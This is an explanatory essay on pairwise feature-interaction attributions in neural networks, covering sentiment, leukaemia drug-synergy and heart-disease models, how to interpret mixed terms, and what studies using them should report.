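A positive mixed term means that two features together raise the explained output by more than their separate contributions add up to, on a weighted average along the path. A negative one means that they raise it by less, or lower it by more. How to read this depends on what each feature does separately:

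| Separate effects | Positive mixed term | Negative mixed term |
|---|---|---|
| Both raise the output | They reinforce each other | They overlap or cancel |
| Both lower the output | They overlap or cancel | They reinforce each other |
| One raises it, one lowers it | The output is higher than their sum | The output is lower than their sum |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment model gives "not bad" a score of +1. It gives 0 with neither word present, −3 with only "bad" and −1 with only "not". Between these points the score is −n − 3b + 5nb, where n and b go from 0 to 1 as each word appears. With a zero baseline, the matrix is:

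| | not | bad | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **not** | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| **bad** | 1.25 | −1.75 | −0.5 |

The joint effect of 5 adds 1.25 to every entry. The self term of "not" (its attribution minus its mixed term) is therefore +0.25, although the word on its own lowers the score by 1.

Scores have the units of the output, but they are not shares of the output. Here one mixed term is larger than the whole output change of 1, because the entries partly cancel. Comparing a pair with the sum of all the absolute entries, which is 4.5, is more informative. The pair accounts for 2.5 of that sum, counting both orders.

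### "Not bad" in two models

Janizek and colleagues found a positive mixed term for "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, and mostly negative mixed terms in the small convolutional network. Readers can compare the signs in the published plots but not the strengths, because the colour scale runs to about ±0.4 for DistilBERT and ±0.0015 for the convolutional network. The same shade therefore stands for a score over 250 times larger in the DistilBERT plot. They do not say whether they computed the scores for logits or probabilities, which could account for some of the difference. They also leave the self terms out of the plots, so readers cannot add up the rows.

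Janizek and colleagues present the comparison as an example of why some models outperform others. DistilBERT classified 91% of the validation reviews correctly, and the convolutional network 82%. One example sentence is not enough to explain that gap. The explanation would be more convincing if the convolutional network's extra errors were concentrated in sentences with negation, and if "not" also reversed positive words in DistilBERT, as in "not good". Supporting a claim about English, rather than about the model, would require people to rate the same sentences with and without each word.

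Another review praises a director's work with a "mainly nonprofessional cast". The self term of "nonprofessional" was negative, but its mixed terms with the surrounding words outweighed it, so the word's attribution was positive, in the film's favour. For the reason given above, the negative self term does not necessarily mean that the word would lower the score by itself.

### Why negative words interact positively

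In the saturation example described earlier, DistilBERT's confidence that the phrase was negative hardly changed with each added adjective:

| Phrase | Confidence |
|---|---|
| a bad movie | 99.81% |
| a bad, terrible movie | 99.83% |
| a bad, terrible, awful movie | 99.84% |
| a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie | 99.84% |

With two adjectives, none of the plotted mixed terms was clearly above zero. The mixed terms between adjectives reached about 0.01 with three adjectives and about 0.02 with four. Each adjective still had a negative mixed term with "movie".

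Suppose the score saturates at −4 and cannot fall further. A single adjective might get an attribution of −4, while four equally strong ones get −1 each. If every pair of adjectives has a mixed term of 0.5, each adjective has a self term of −2.5, and its three mixed terms raise its total to −1. Each adjective is still evidence for a negative review, but it lowers the score less when the others are present.

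The conversion from logits to probabilities is only part of the explanation. The confidences correspond to log-odds of about 6.26 for one adjective and 6.44 for four, so adding three adjectives raised the log-odds by less than 0.2, even though log-odds have no upper limit. This suggests that the adjectives are largely redundant within the network itself. They may not be redundant to people, but testing that would require ratings on a scale that can distinguish bad films from even worse ones.

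### Venetoclax and Artemisinin

The leukaemia data contain 12,362 samples, each recording how one patient's cells responded to a pair of drugs. The model has 1,235 features: 46 indicators for the drugs, 112 counts of the molecules they target, and 1,077 summaries of gene activity. The summaries are nodes inside the network that combine 15,377 gene measurements into known biological pathways, so the matrix explains only the part of the network after these nodes.

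The drug Venetoclax was the most important feature. It generally raised the predicted response, but the amount varied between samples, and Janizek and colleagues traced some of this variation to the drug given with it. Its mixed term with Artemisinin was negative, so the model predicted a weaker response to the pair than the drugs' separate contributions would give. This term was more negative in patients with higher activity in a pathway of cancer genes, which may indicate a three-way effect. Plotting a pair's mixed term against a third feature is a simple way to look for such effects.

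This interaction, which the paper calls strong, is small compared with the attributions it is meant to explain. The plotted scores go down to about −0.003, while Venetoclax's attributions lie between about −0.05 and 0.15. Some of the interaction may be in other entries of the matrix, because the drugs' targets are separate features. If the two drugs have no target in common, adding the scores for each drug's indicator and targets would give a better total.

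The model was trained only on data from drug pairs. To check the result, the researchers used measurements of single drugs to calculate a combination index, which compares the doses a pair needs to kill half the cells with the doses each drug needs alone. An index below 1 means synergy, and an index above 1 means antagonism. Among samples treated with Venetoclax and Artemisinin, the interaction scores were higher in the synergistic group (p = 2.31 × 10⁻⁴), which shows that the model had learned real differences between samples.

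This does not confirm the negative sign, however. Every sample contains exactly two drugs, so the data do not determine what the model should predict for one drug or none. Adding

c(x₁ + … + x₄₆ − 2)²

to the model, where the x's are the drug indicators, would leave its prediction for every sample unchanged. But it would shift the mixed term of every drug pair by c/2, which could make any of them positive or negative. The shift would be the same for all samples with a given pair, so a comparison between two groups of those samples cannot detect it.

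The combination index and the interaction score also have different zero points. If the two drugs were the same drug under two names, the index would be exactly 1, but the interaction score would normally be negative, because the pair would have the effect of one drug instead of the sum of two. The direction of the output is unclear too. According to the appendix, the model predicts the dose needed to kill half the cells, where lower is better, yet the paper treats higher scores as a better response. Presumably the researchers reversed the scale.

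Laboratory studies of two close relatives of Artemisinin found synergy with Venetoclax. In *A combination of Dihydroartemisinin and Venetoclax enhances antitumor effect in AML*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured an index below 1 in three leukaemia cell lines and in cells from all eight patients they tested. In *Artesunate improves venetoclax plus cytarabine AML cell targeting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that artesunate and Venetoclax killed leukaemia cell lines synergistically. Both studies suggest that the synergy involves MCL-1, a protein that helps cells survive Venetoclax and that the combinations reduce.

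These results are a good reason not to conclude from a negative score that Artemisinin weakens Venetoclax. That conclusion would require measuring each drug alone and both together, at several doses, in the same patients' cells. The results do not show that the model was wrong, since the drugs, doses and exposure times may all differ from those in its data.

Another model trained on the same data might also give different scores. Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, which uses data from the same leukaemia project. They trained 20 models of each of three types on resampled versions of a simulated dataset with correlated features. The features ranked most important varied considerably from model to model. Within each type, the more accurate models were not significantly better at finding the features that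 truly mattered. Explaining ensembles of models gave better and more stable results.

The variation in attribution scores between networks has been measured for single features. Pair scores are unlikely to be more stable, so it is worth averaging the interaction matrices of several networks and reporting how much each score varies. Averaging won't remove an error that all the networks share.

### From single patients to general patterns

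The heart disease model has 13 features. Janizek and colleagues trained it on 238 of the 298 patients, and it classified 52 of the other 60 correctly. They computed Expected Hessians for each patient and plotted the scores against the feature values, which revealed three patterns:

- A higher maximum heart rate during exercise lowered the predicted risk, and more so for men than for women.
- ST-segment depression, a change in the heart's electrical signal during exercise, mattered less when many major vessels contained calcium.
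- Calcium in the vessels raised the predicted risk less for women than for men.

Plotting the signed scores is better than averaging them, because positive and negative scores can cancel. If the model contains a·x_i x_j, the two features are uncorrelated, and the patients themselves serve as baselines, the average mixed term is zero however large a is. Even a consistent pattern produces scores of both signs. For example, a woman with calcium in several vessels has a negative score for sex and calcium, while a woman with calcium in none tends to have a positive score because her count is below the typical baseline patient's.

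Janizek and colleagues connect the third pattern to the under-recognition of heart disease in women. They also write that women are less likely than men to have clinically manifest disease at the same level of risk factors. The scores fit both the claim that doctors miss the disease in women and the claim that women have less of it. Separating the two would require examining women and men equally thoroughly, whatever their symptoms, and in larger numbers. In this dataset, only 65 patients had calcium in exactly one vessel, and about a third of all patients were women.

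The model also predicted a higher risk for patients without chest pain than for those with angina. The researchers suspect a problem with how the data encode some features, or a bias in the data set. For example, patients without pain may have been examined only if something else seemed wrong. Medical advice based on an accurate description of this model could therefore still be bad. Sarpong and Commey found that published applied papers make causal claims from attributions alone. Inferring from this matrix that calcium is less dangerous for women would be the same mistake.

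A plot of the raw data can at least show whether the model's pattern is present in the data. In the pulsar classifier, the largest positive interactions occurred where the kurtosis of the pulse profile, a measure of its shape, was between 0 and 2. In the training data, the other feature in the pair helps to separate pulsars from interference within that range.

### Pairs that make no sense

Some scores do not fit any obvious reading of a sentence. In a favourable review containing the phrase "a good script", the mixed term for "a" and "good" was negative. In an unfavourable review containing "this english trifle", the mixed term for "this" and "english" was positive. Janizek and colleagues offer two general explanations. The training data may contain too few examples of the possible word combinations, or the model may have learned effects of three or more words that pair scores cannot represent.

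Larger effects can even reverse the sign of a pair score. For

f = x₁x₂ − 3x₁x₂x₃

at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the first term adds 1/4 to Γ₁₂ and the second subtracts 1/3. The score is −1/12, although the first two features reinforce each other whenever the third is absent.

The two explanations need different tests. To check for an effect involving more than two words, one can compute the odd pair's four-point difference twice for each other word in the sentence, once with that word present and once with it at its baseline. If removing "script" changes the sign for "a" and "good", the pair score includes a three-word effect. To check for too little training data, one can count the training sentences that contain both words and retrain the model on a different sample. If the score changes sign after retraining, it is not worth interpreting.

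If the score holds up under both tests and a change of baseline, the model has probably learned an odd pattern. Janizek and colleagues wonder, for instance, whether their data set favours English films. Writing down the expected pairs before computing the scores also helps, because almost any pair of words can seem meaningful afterwards.

### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. The first three items are the model and output, the features and how the plots display them, and the baseline. The next four are how the method represents absent features, which path or sampling scheme it uses, which axioms it satisfies and how large the approximation error is. The last three are randomization checks, measures of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes. One of their examples describes an IG analysis of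 an image classifier in a single paragraph, including the blurred baseline, the 200 steps and an integration error below 1%.

Most of this carries over to an interaction matrix, but pair scores need some further details. A report should give at least:

1. The output explained, including the class, whether it is a logit or a probability, and what a higher value means.
2. The baseline, or the source and number of sampled baselines. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if the researcher leaves the baseline out or presents the result as the one correct answer.
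3. Any smoothing, with the value of β and the resulting change in the model's outputs and IG attributions.
4. The number of interpolation points and the rule for placing and weighting them.
5. The completeness error, both for the whole matrix and for the worst row. IG has one total to check, while a matrix also has one for every feature.
6. Whether a pair's score is Γ_ij or Γ_ij + Γ_ji. In the "not bad" example, this decides whether the score is 1.25 or 2.5.
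7. The grouping of coordinates, such as embedding coordinates into words, and whether the analyst took absolute values before or after adding them up.

The original checklist doesn't cover smoothing or the factor of 2, because IG works on ReLU networks as they are and gives each feature only one score. Showing the self terms is also useful, because readers need them to add up the rows, and so is stating how many trained models the scores come from.

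The three main applications in Janizek and colleagues' paper cover most of the list, but not all of it:

| | Sentiment (DistilBERT) | Drug response | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Logit or probability not stated | Direction unclear | Logit or probability not stated |
| Baseline | Embedding of the padding token | All zeros | Training patients |
| Smoothing | None needed (GELU) | None needed (tanh) | None needed (trained with SoftPlus) |
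| Points | 256 | More than 256 | 200 samples |
| Completeness error | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pair score | Γ_ij | Γ_ij | Γ_ij |
| Grouping | Coordinates added up into words | Drugs, targets and pathways kept separate | None |

The missing completeness error matters most for the drug model, because the mixed terms for Venetoclax and Artemisinin are only a few thousandths. An error that is negligible for the whole matrix could be larger than these terms.
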